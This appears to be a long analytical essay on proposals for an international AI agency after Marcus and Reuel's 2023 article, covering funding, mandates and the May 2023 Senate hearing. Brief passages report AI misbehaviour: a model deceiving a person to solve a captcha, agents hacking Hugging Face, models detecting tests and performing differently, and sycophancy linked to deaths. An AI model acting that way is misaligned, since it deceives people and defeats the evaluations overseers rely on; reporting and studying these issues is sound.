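Marcus added that common standards would help the climate, since nobody should want to train 193 models for 193 countries. Companies rarely need to train a separate model for each country, though. ChatGPT returned to Italy within about a month of the country's order against it, without a special Italian model. Common rules would mainly save companies legal work.

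There is little sign of what happened next. CATAI lost one of its three founders, Karen Bakker, within weeks. Marcus wrote in *Karen Bakker, 1971-2023* that she fell ill in June, worked on the centre until almost her final days, and died on 14 August. She had the widest experience of public policy on the team, and Marcus credited her with teaching him much of what he knew about how governments work.

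Neither Marcus nor Omidyar Network seems to have published the size of any grant. In his announcement, Marcus calls Omidyar Network a partner but gives no sum. CATAI does not appear in Omidyar Network's list of current investments, which runs to March 2024, or in its *Form 990-PF*, the tax return in which it had to list every grant it paid in 2024. CATAI was also not among the partners that Omidyar Network (2023) named that December when it announced $30 million for work on generative AI.

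CATAI could still have received money, because a payment made and completed in 2023 would appear in neither list, and some entries name only a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds money for a smaller project. The lists show what Omidyar Network usually paid for this kind of work. In 2023 it approved $200,000 for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, $150,000 for the Center for AI and Digital Policy and $100,000 for the AI Now Institute. A grant of that size would have paid for one or two people for a year.

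CATAI seems never to have published a toolkit or named a government that used one. More than a year after its launch, *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) listed it among the useful projects "already in development". In 2026 the World Economic Forum's profile of Marcus still described him as CATAI's chief executive.

### Harris and Deb's interim agency

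In September 2024, David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb published a paper proposing that one or more philanthropists fund an Interim International AI Institution (IIAII, pronounced "aye-aye") so that it could start work at once. The donors would hand the institution and its assets to the UN within three years. Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to manage research at Meta. Deb was then managing director of responsible technology at Omidyar Network.

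They had in mind 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place. The experts' first job would be to help any government that was writing an AI law, by providing lawyers, engineers, translators and advice on getting the law passed. They would also draft and test a worldwide licensing standard for AI systems, so that it was ready when a country wanted to adopt it. In addition, they would detect AI-driven misinformation campaigns, get rival standards bodies to work together, and record what went wrong for a successor body. The plan covered much of what CATAI had promised, but with a proper staff.

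Harris and Deb put the cost in the "tens of millions of dollars" and call it "easily funded". If the gift were $30 million, the sum would be:

- 55 experts for three years is 165 person-years.
- $30 million divided by 165 is about $180,000 per person-year.

The amount per expert has to cover salary, pension, office, travel, meetings and computing. It rises to $200,000 with 50 experts and falls to about $167,000 with 60. A gift of $20 million would provide about $120,000 each, while $90 million, the top of "tens of millions", would provide about $545,000.

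The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million, or around €170,000 a head, which suggests that $180,000 is roughly normal for an international agency. But the IAEA's treaty status generally exempts its staff from national income tax on their salaries, an exemption that employees of a private nonprofit don't get. Experienced AI researchers can also earn several times as much at a leading company. With $30 million, the IIAII could probably hire good lawyers and policy experts, but it would struggle to keep engineers who can audit the newest models.

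Harris and Deb also want the IIAII to build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give university researchers access to computing power and data, but the budget would not cover it. The task force that designed the American version put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Harris and Deb suggest that companies could be made to reserve some of their capacity for researchers, but that would take a law, which a private institution cannot pass.

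How easily philanthropists could have paid for an IIAII depends on the year. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with about a third going to governance and policy. That is about $17 million a year for governance, so an IIAII costing $10 million a year would have taken more than half. Funding it alone would also have strained Omidyar Network, which awarded $37.7 million in grants in 2024 and $23.5 million in 2025, according to its accounts (Omidyar Network 2026). Its largest single payment in 2024 was $1.25 million, to the Santa Fe Institute.

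A coalition of foundations could have afforded the IIAII. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that ten large American foundations, including Ford, Open Society and Omidyar Network, had promised at least $200 million. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced that ten foundations would spend $500 million over five years. One-tenth of the $500 million would have paid for the IIAII for five years at $10 million a year.

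The foundations preferred to support many existing groups. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the first awards. Nobody appears to have funded the IIAII, and lack of money was probably not the reason. Small grants to established groups are safer for a foundation than a large grant to a new institution, and few foundations want to be responsible for something that looks like a world regulator.

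### Turner, Gates and the handover

Harris and Deb's main precedent is CNN founder Ted Turner's 1997 promise of $1 billion to the UN. The United States was then withholding more than $1 billion in dues in protest at the UN's inefficiency. Turner set up the UN Foundation to pass on his money, and it has since channelled hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. The UN kept control of how the gift was used through its own fund, and the deputy secretary-general chairs that fund's advisory board.

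Their second precedent is the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2018 and 2019 the foundation gave $531 million, about 9% of the WHO's budget. Only the United States gave more, at $893 million, or about 15%. Harris and Deb put the foundation's total gifts to the WHO since 1998 at well over $5 billion.

The Turner and Gates gifts show that private donors can keep an international body going when governments don't provide enough money. But both men gave to organisations that governments had founded decades before, with members, rules and officials who could refuse the money. The IIAII would have had none of these in its first three years. Its donors would have chosen the first director, who would have chosen the experts.

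Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a closer match. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to start it in 2000, and governments joined in and now provide most of its money. Gavi is a private foundation under Swiss law, and Switzerland granted it the privileges of an international organisation in 2009. This supports Harris and Deb's view that private money can start a public institution. The Gates Foundation still has a permanent seat on Gavi's board, however, which shows that a founding donor may stay. Gavi's job was also easier, because cheap vaccines give governments a good reason to cooperate, which a draft licensing law for their AI companies may not.

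The handover is the weakest part of the plan. Harris and Deb accept that the body would need a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run, which is why they chose the word "interim". However, its most influential work would come before it had that mandate. If a dozen countries adopted the IIAII's licensing standard in the body's first three years, the UN would inherit rules that its members had never discussed. Marcus and Reuel had warned that early choices tend to stick.

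The UN would also have to want the institution and be able to pay for it. The institution's staff would cost about $10 million a year, and the UN has had to cut its budget because members pay late or not at all. By the time a three-year gift made in September 2024 ran out, the UN would already have AI bodies of its own.

Harris and Deb write that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and that the funders' power would need checks. They suggest that civil society groups advise the donors. This would be a stronger safeguard if the groups did not depend on the same donors. The projects they praise include Humane Intelligence, the Data & Society Research Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and CATAI. Omidyar Network has funded the first three and was a partner of the fourth.

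The paper discloses Deb's position at the front, and there is nothing improper in a foundation manager arguing that foundations should give more. But Deb's position means that the most detailed plan for funding an agency like Marcus and Reuel's comes partly from a likely donor. The publisher, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, received $190,000 from Omidyar Network in 2022.

### What other bodies cost

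| Body | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| IIAII (proposed) | About $10 million a year, if the gift is $30 million | One or more philanthropists |
| IAEA | A little over €400 million a year, plus voluntary gifts | Member states, with the United States paying about a quarter |
| CERN | More than 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year | Member states, with Germany paying about a fifth |
| Current AI | $400 million promised at launch, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | The French government, foundations and companies |

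The IAEA spends more than a third of its regular budget on safeguards, and CERN spends much of its money on building and running machines. An AI agency that wrote standards and devised tests would not need inspectors in 191 states or a collider, so it could cost far less than either organization. It would still need more than the IIAII's budget if it did the research Marcus and Reuel had in mind. Six days after their article came out, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. That was about four times the hypothetical $30 million, and it funded one country's research on a narrower range of problems.

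Current AI comes closest to the funding that Marcus and Reuel described. It started in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with money from the French state, foundations such as MacArthur and Ford, and companies including Google and Salesforce. Its founder, Martin Tisné, came from an AI initiative within the Omidyars' group of organisations. Governments, big business and society, represented by foundations, together promised more than thirteen times the hypothetical IIAII gift.

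However, Current AI is a fund, not an agency. It pays for public-interest AI, such as open datasets and tools that anyone can use, and has no say over what companies release, so it is easy for Google to support. Google would have more to lose from an agency that audited its chatbot and published the results, and its willingness to pay for open datasets does not show how it would treat such an agency.

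### Who pays and what they can ask for

Marcus gave regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates, as a reason for launching CATAI. He feared that shrewd executives would persuade governments to adopt rules that kept out smaller competitors and did little about misinformation or cybercrime. He wrote that governments had so far offered photo opportunities, which gave him little confidence that scientists and civil society would have real power. He suggested that philanthropists could start something "faster and more independent" than governments and technology companies would produce together.

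Company money is the most obvious danger to the agency's neutrality. The agency could come to depend on sums that are trivial to a firm like Google, and fear of losing the next payment could influence its audits even if the firm made no threat. The danger is smaller when payment is mandatory. Since 1992, drug makers have had to pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, whether or not the drug is approved. These fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs. Critics say the fees make the FDA too eager to meet the industry's deadlines, but no single company can punish it by withholding payment. A private nonprofit cannot impose such a fee. It can only charge companies that want its certificate, and those companies can switch to a more lenient certifier.

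Companies can also capture an agency without funding it. The agency needs their models, data and explanations, and it hires from the same small group of engineers. An auditor earning $180,000 who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid criticizing it. Marcus's plan to rely on philanthropists does not address this.

Government dues are steadier, and a formula spreads them over many payers, but the largest payer can still exert pressure. The United States was withholding its UN dues when Turner made his gift, and it left the WHO in January 2026. If Washington stopped paying the IAEA, the agency would lose about a quarter of its regular budget, a severe loss that it could probably survive. If a single donor funded the whole IIAII, the agency could not survive losing that donor.

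Voluntary gifts from governments can be as restrictive as private ones. Most of the WHO's income comes from donors, including governments, who specify how it must be spent. This lets them give polio more attention than diabetes, for example. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues to half of its core budget by about 2030 so that it could set its own priorities.

Philanthropists are more independent of AI companies than governments' industry advisers are, as Marcus hoped, but they have their own views. Harris and Deb describe a long-running dispute between people who study AI's present harms and people who worry about human extinction, each backed by different foundations. Omidyar Network belongs mostly to the first camp. In November 2023 one of its senior vice-presidents, quoted in Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*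 (2023), spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". A month later, Axios reported that its $30 million was meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. In 2024 it gave the Aspen Institute $120,000 for a project called "Beyond EA", presumably a reference to effective altruism, the movement whose donors have funded much of the work on extinction risk.

Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to consider both short-term and long-term risks. An agency that relied on Omidyar Network might have found it easier to pay for a hiring audit than for research on loss of control, and one that relied on an effective altruist donor might have had the opposite problem. Neither donor would have to interfere, because grant applicants read a foundation's website and propose what they think it will like.

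Donors can also have money in the industry. Omidyar Network announced in 2023 that its work on generative AI would include investing in venture capital funds, which back companies that use the technology in fields such as healthcare and chip design. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, the more sceptical foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, tend to have no connection to the technology industry. Marcus's argument for philanthropic independence is therefore stronger for some philanthropists than for others.

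Philanthropy seems a good way to start an agency but a poor way to fund it in the long term. Marcus did not claim otherwise. He expected governments to play an important role and hoped that CATAI would get them to act faster. The obvious safeguard is to have several kinds of funder and limit how much any one can give. The World Anti-Doping Agency gets about half its income from governments and half from the Olympic movement. If no funder gave more than a tenth of a $10 million budget, losing one would mean losing at most five or six of the agency's 55 experts.

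An endowment, a sum that the agency invests and never spends, would give it the most independence. American foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which is also roughly what a fund can spend without shrinking. At that rate, an agency would need $200 million, the minimum that the ten foundations promised in November 2023, to produce $10 million a year. Neither donors nor anyone else could then put pressure on the agency by withholding payments, but outsiders could also do little except ignore it if it did poor work or lost its neutrality.

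## From present harms to catastrophic risk

The agency's staff would have had to choose which dangers to work on, no matter who funded it. Marcus and Reuel write that "both short-term and long-term risks must be considered". The dangers they name range from a false accusation against one professor to the end of humanity, but they assign the agency work on only some of them.

| Harm | What Marcus and Reuel write about it | Task for the agency |
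|---|---|---|
| False statements about real people | ChatGPT's invented accusation against a law professor | None, though auditing tools might help |
| Biased hiring | An employer asks ChatGPT to judge a candidate's file | Work out policy and build auditing tools |
| Election manipulation | Faked statements by candidates, and a threat to the 2024 American election | Part of the misinformation task: measure it and consider penalties |
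| Medical misinformation | A phrase in a list of deliberate abuses | Part of the same task |
| Cybercrime | A warning from Europol, the EU's police agency | None |
| New toxins | A warning from scientists | None |
| Runaway agents | AutoGPT and BabyAGI "may or may not prove to be safe" | Keep experts on call |
| Long-term risk to humanity | Something that others "speculate" about | None, beyond the line that such risks must be considered |

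The proposal lists eight harms and gives the agency a task for four of them, three of which were already familiar in 2023. It sets no task for toxins or the risk to humanity, the two harms that could kill the most people.

Lack of space partly explains this, but Marcus and Reuel could have described a toxin task in one sentence. For example, the agency could keep a confidential set of chemistry questions and check which chatbots answer them. OpenAI's list of 12 concerns about GPT-4, which Marcus and Reuel mention, included both weapons and cybersecurity. They probably preferred examples that nobody could dismiss as science fiction.

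### Mediocre AI

In March 2023, about three weeks before the proposal, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that people wrongly equated the risks of AI with those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most mental work. In the near term he was more worried about "MAI risk", his term for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and connected to the outside world.

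He reasoned that the damage anyone can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which often depends on access. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Language models did little harm while only researchers had them, but by 2023 criminals knew about them and companies were connecting them to other software. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. OpenAI had also observed a model tricking a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

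Marcus then described how mediocre AI, without superintelligence, could lead to a catastrophe. Terrorists might use language models for planning and mass propaganda, and their attacks might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He did not estimate the probability. He said the 1% figure he had posted on Twitter was only a thought experiment, "but it's not 0%".

The agent incidents of 2026 support his point about access, since an agent with no internet connection cannot hijack a website. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face also had to be good at hacking, and a 2023 AutoGPT with the same connection would probably have failed. Similarly, a chatbot that gets its chemistry wrong is little help to someone trying to make a toxin. For these harms, the danger grows as models improve, even without new access.

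Marcus also wrote that he did not see computers rapidly improving themselves as "an immediate possibility", and he and Reuel placed this danger in the long term. Less than four years later, in November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

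Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, asked Marcus to rank AI against the world's other dangers. Marcus called the ranking "a bit of a red-herring". Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis or that governments should drop seatbelt laws. This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI deserves no attention, but it does not help an agency director divide a fixed staff. If the 55 or so experts in Harris and Deb's plan split their time evenly among the eight harms in the table, each harm would get the equivalent of about seven experts.

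### Marcus and the doomsday debate

Marcus said in March 2023 that the choice between present and future risks was "not an either/or situation". Over the next 18 months he put increasing weight on present risks. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He had signed the March letter calling for a pause but not the short statement on "the risk of extinction" that Sam Altman and others put out at the end of May, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted.

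That autumn Britain was preparing the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Marcus complained that the summit "appears to be focusing primarily on long-term AI risk", meaning machines that escape human control. He thought the worry was legitimate, but he supported a CERN for AI safety and global governance only "so long as we balance the portfolio of risks".

By September 2024, Marcus suspected that AI executives talked about doomsday to distract people from problems they did not know how to fix, such as copyright and biased hiring (Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). He said in the interview that a chatbot will probably not recommend a candidate for a programming job if their CV mentions ballet, because few programmers in its training data were dancers. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction in this way, so a company can talk about it without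 immediate consequences.

Nobody can test a claim about executives' motives. Many people with no stake in an AI company also worry about extinction, and some of them want to stop the companies altogether. But a company benefits if regulators overlook the products it is selling, and OpenAI's own plan for an international agency would have led regulators to do so.

### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

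On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman and Marcus testified together in the Senate, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. In it, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than AGI.

The agency OpenAI proposed would have had much stronger powers than the one in the Economist article. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. But the rules would apply only above an unspecified threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Below it, companies and open-source projects would need no licences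 or audits of this kind, because OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies.

The agency would also have had only one purpose, to reduce existential risk. OpenAI wanted it to leave issues such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries. The law professor, the job candidate and the voter who sees a faked speech would have had to rely on their own governments.

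There is a good argument for concentrating on the most powerful systems, because inspectors do better with a few large targets than with millions of small ones. OpenAI feared that applying the same standards to weaker systems would "water down" the attention paid to the most dangerous ones. The plan was also convenient for OpenAI because it exempted everything the company was selling.

Marcus and Reuel mention cybercrime and toxins but give their agency nothing to do about them, and OpenAI's agency would have ignored both unless governments set the threshold low. Yet a model does not have to be exceptionally capable to pose either danger. In July 2026 the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, written by 40 scientists, found that AI was progressively lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the risk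 remained poorly understood.

### The case for a wide mandate

One reason to put all these risks under one agency is that testers face many of the same problems with each. According to the United Nations panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some can recognise that they are being tested and perform differently. These problems can spoil a hiring audit as easily as a test for weapons knowledge. Secret test questions, a database of incidents and access to models would help with both.

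Research on a present harm can also help with a future one. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, and the panel links this to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also considers sycophancy a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment is the main problem for anyone worried about losing control of more powerful systems. The overlap is limited, however, because a hiring audit requires invented CVs and an employment lawyer, while a toxin test requires chemists with security clearances.

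A wide mandate can also attract more governments. Most countries have no leading AI company, so an agency limited to superintelligence would offer them protection but little else. Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, quoted in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), said developing countries feared that AI would leave them too far behind to catch up. Tammsaar co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covered topics from economic development to children's rights. The Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

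The most prominent international effort with a narrower scope, the International AI Safety Report, has the backing of fewer governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations nominated advisers. The comparison is rough, because sending a minister to Geneva for two days does not commit a country to anything.

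The third advantage is that evidence on present harms already exists. The panel reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. It also cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An agency could publish useful work on such problems in its first year and earn some trust before taking on harder ones.

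However, the strength of current evidence is a poor guide for dividing an agency's whole budget. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. An agency that funded work only where the evidence was strongest would mainly study harms that had already happened.

Marcus and Reuel's list includes neither of the panel's examples, nor chatbots that encourage suicidal users. These omissions are probably the best argument for a wide mandate. Nobody in 2023 could have written a complete list of harms, and an agency with a wide mandate could take up new ones without asking its members for permission.

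### The case against

International agencies are most useful when a harm crosses borders. A pathogen released in one country can kill people in every other, and a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital on another continent. When an employer in Ohio rejects a woman because of a chatbot's advice, the harm stays in the United States, and an American court can deal with it. Countries also disagree about what counts as discrimination, and even more about what speech to allow.

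By this standard, Marcus and Reuel divided the agency's work badly. Cybercrime, toxins, runaway agents and the risk to humanity cross borders most easily, but of these, they give the agency a task only for runaway agents. They could answer that the product crosses borders even if the harm does not, since the same chatbot advises employers in Ohio and Kenya. That justifies a shared test for bias, but each country could still set its own pass mark.

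A broad remit also gives every government something to object to. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, even a narrower mandate might not break the deadlock.

The UN panel shows how a body with a wide scope can get around the problem. Its members come from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, among other countries, and they covered deepfakes, jobs, child safety and loss of control in one document. They could do this partly because their mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and because no member has to endorse every point. The General Assembly also barred them from considering military uses of AI, which excluded the military side of chemical and biological weapons. An agency that wrote rules would have found it much harder to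 cover so many issues.

The last objection is that urgent dangers may get crowded out. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists AI's broad social and economic implications first among the Geneva meeting's themes, the gap between rich and poor countries second and safety third. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs afterwards saw emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Loss of control was not among them. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the organisers for putting opportunities and capacity ahead of both safety and human rights, so people worried about present harms had reason to complain too.

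Marcus had feared the opposite at Bletchley. Both fears are reasonable, because whoever sets the agenda decides which risks are neglected, and that power matters more when the mandate is wide. An agency could guard against this with a charter that reserves a minimum share of the budget for each kind of risk.

### Who decides what is false

The most hostile reply to the Economist article came from a Reason Foundation commentator and concerned a single remark, that the agency "could ask, for instance, how wide-scale spreading of misinformation might be penalised". Penalising misinformation requires someone to decide what it is, and the commentator objected that the agency's experts would decide this for everyone else.

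The commentator accepts that governments, not the agency, would impose the penalties. But a ruler who wanted to silence critics could then say that an independent body of experts had found their claims false. The commentator compares the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 and soon disbanded after an outcry, and warns that experts are people and will sooner or later abuse their power.

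The commentary also challenges the agency's structure. It argues that governments and technology companies would have great influence over it, and that someone would have to choose who represents "society at large". The IAEA and ICAO have limited, measurable goals that governments agree to, whereas the millions of people who use chatbots cannot join such agreements. Enforcing rules on chatbot users would require monitoring what they do.

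Some of this criticism is unfair. The commentator complains that Marcus and Reuel do not discuss AI's benefits in fields such as medicine, but their second sentence mentions its uses in education and medicine. The commentator also puts "found to have spread misinformation" in quotation marks, though the phrase does not appear in the article, and omits the word "wide-scale" from the paraphrase. The charge of scaremongering is fairer, since Marcus and Reuel raise toxins and human extinction but propose nothing specific about either.

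The argument about political cover is strong. Since March 2022, Russia has threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about its armed forces. The Russian government can jail its critics without an agency's support, but it would cite an agency that agreed with it. A truly global agency would probably include Russia, and the agency's staff would have to decide which claims about the war in Ukraine were false.

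Marcus and Reuel only suggested a question for the agency to ask, but asking how misinformation might be penalised assumes that somebody should penalise it.

A better reply is that the agency could measure misinformation without penalizing anyone. It could estimate that 5% of posts about vaccines are false without naming who wrote them, and the estimate could still be useful despite errors that would make a penalty unjust. But fact-checkers would have to label particular posts, and other scientists would want to check those labels, so the agency would have to remove the posters' names and share the labels only with researchers it trusted. Critics would still dispute its definitions, but a disputed statistic does much less harm than a wrongful fine.

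Governments that do want penalties could apply them to methods rather than claims. The UN panel warns of "synthetic consensus", in which somebody uses AI to fake broad public agreement. A court can establish that one person ran 10,000 fake accounts, or cloned a candidate's voice, without ruling on whether what they said was true. Such a law would not cover a sincere influencer who recommends a useless cancer cure, but that gap is probably acceptable. For slander and fraud, courts already judge truth case by case, with evidence from both sides and a right of appeal.

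Marcus and Reuel would have lost very little by leaving out penalties, since none of their three questions about misinformation depends on penalties. OpenAI avoided the dispute by leaving rules on speech to individual countries.

### Which risks governments favour now

By late 2026 there were both broad and narrow international efforts. The UN's are broad, and its choice of chairs for its scientific panel reflects this. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, has warned of an "information Armageddon", while Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, says science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But the panel only assesses evidence, and the Geneva meeting produced a summary. The narrower International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations either, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and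 Safeguards*.

The most ambitious recent proposal for commitments between governments leans towards extreme risk. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
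- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Biased hiring and misinformation do not appear on the list, though openness and independent checks would help with both.

Burnham relied partly on Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, when he announced this. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, which might seem to confirm Marcus's suspicion that executives steer politicians towards doomsday scenarios. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

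The 2023 proposal mentioned cybercrime without assigning a task to address it, but Britain now funds work against it. Burnham said that AI tools had probably enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. The government put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The UN panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so governments should have the broad assessment in the same year that Britain asks them to sign the narrower agreement.

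## How policymakers and technologists responded

In the spring of 2023, several powerful people called for international rules on AI. Marcus tended to count them as allies, but hardly any endorsed the agency he and Reuel had described. Some wanted treaties, and others wanted a research collaboration or an inspectorate for superintelligence.

### Pichai and Hinton

CBS broadcast its interview with Google chief executive Sundar Pichai two days before the article came out, so he could not have been endorsing it. According to a *Guardian* report that Jagonews24 reposted, Pichai wanted a global framework for AI similar to the treaties on nuclear arms, and feared that competition would push safety concerns aside.

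The kind of treaty Pichai described binds governments and usually takes years to negotiate, whereas Marcus and Reuel wanted a nonprofit immediately. It also would have required nothing of Google until governments had agreed among themselves. His remarks are good evidence that the head of a leading AI company accepted global rules in principle, but not that he wanted an agency to audit Google's chatbot.

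Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he worried about false content online, misuse by bad actors and systems that learn unexpected behaviour. Marcus replied that he agreed with every word and had made the same points at TED less than two weeks earlier. Hinton thought the best hope was for "the world's leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling the technology". He also thought nobody should scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it. Marcus concluded that Hinton had independently reached "a very similar place".

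In the remark that Marcus quoted, Hinton agreed with the research half of the proposal. He did not mention common rules, auditors or a new organisation, and scientists can collaborate without these. The agreement was still notable because the two men had argued for years about whether neural networks understand anything.

### The Senate hearing

The proposal got its most public discussion on 16 May 2023, when Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, opened by playing a recording of his voice, cloned by software from his speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT.

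In his opening statement, Marcus told the senators that the world might need a neutral international organisation modelled on CERN, with AI safety as its subject. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, took CERN to be an "international arbiter of nuclear research" and asked which American agency could meet the challenge Marcus had described. Marcus answered that several could help, but that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with. He then mentioned the Economist article and its idea of an international agency.

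Durbin pointed out that a great American agency would have jurisdiction over American companies but not over "what's going to bombard us from outside the United States". He asked how an international body could get the authority to regulate everybody fairly.

Marcus said Durbin's question was "probably over my pay grade". He wanted the United States to take the lead, thought the whole world had to be involved, and expected companies to support common rules because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. He was also encouraged by the agreement between Republicans and Democrats in the room. The article had left out the issue Durbin raised, and four weeks later Marcus still had no answer to it.

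Altman then asked to speak and said he wanted to "echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". Marcus (2023) recalls in *Controlling AI* that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus was caught off guard and suggested that Altman tell the Senate, but never expected him to do it.

Altman's reasons differed from Marcus's. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and pointed to the small number of competitive chips, the supply chain behind them and America's power over the companies involved. He thought these would let the United States set standards that other countries would have to work with. This explains where an agency's authority might come from more realistically than anything in the article, but the Chinese government would not regard a body that relied on American control of chips as neutral.

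Altman qualified his support before the hearing ended. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, said that a world organisation would never get this right unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some standards or controls had global effect. This position was compatible with an American licensing regime that other countries had to accept.

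Senator Chris Coons asked which body was best placed to bring countries together. He suggested the IPCC as a model because it had given governments a shared scientific baseline on climate change even where they disagreed about policy. He also wanted the international body for AI to "reflect our values", after expressing concern that China was insisting on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's. These two aims are in tension, since China takes part in the IPCC partly because the IPCC does not exist to promote American values. Marcus said that the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, should be involved, but that he was not qualified to choose the right model.

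After sitting through the whole hearing, Peter Welch decided that Congress needed a new agency because it could not keep up with technology by itself. He had more confidence in an American agency than in international discussions, and thought that making rules that worked at home was the better way to lead. Altman said it was possible to do both.

Nobody asked Montgomery about a global agency. IBM wanted what she called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, much as in the EU's draft AI Act. When Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate AI, she said "I don't think so", because existing regulators could already act in their own fields. She softened this later, saying yes when Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency. Her approach would leave an international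 agency with less to do, because a national employment regulator, for example, could enforce a rule about hiring whichever country the model came from.

The most useful warnings came from senators talking about American agencies. Blumenthal said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He thought regulation had five failures for every success, and named the IAEA as an example. Josh Hawley said agencies usually ended up controlled by the industries they regulated, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus did not object to lawsuits but said they could take a decade or more, and he agreed that industry control was a danger.

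Marcus and Altman had both supported a global body earlier in the morning, but neither man's priorities included one when John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus chose a safety review before any product reached 100 million people, a monitoring agency with the authority "to call things back", and money for research into trustworthy AI. Altman chose a licensing agency, a set of safety tests and independent audits.

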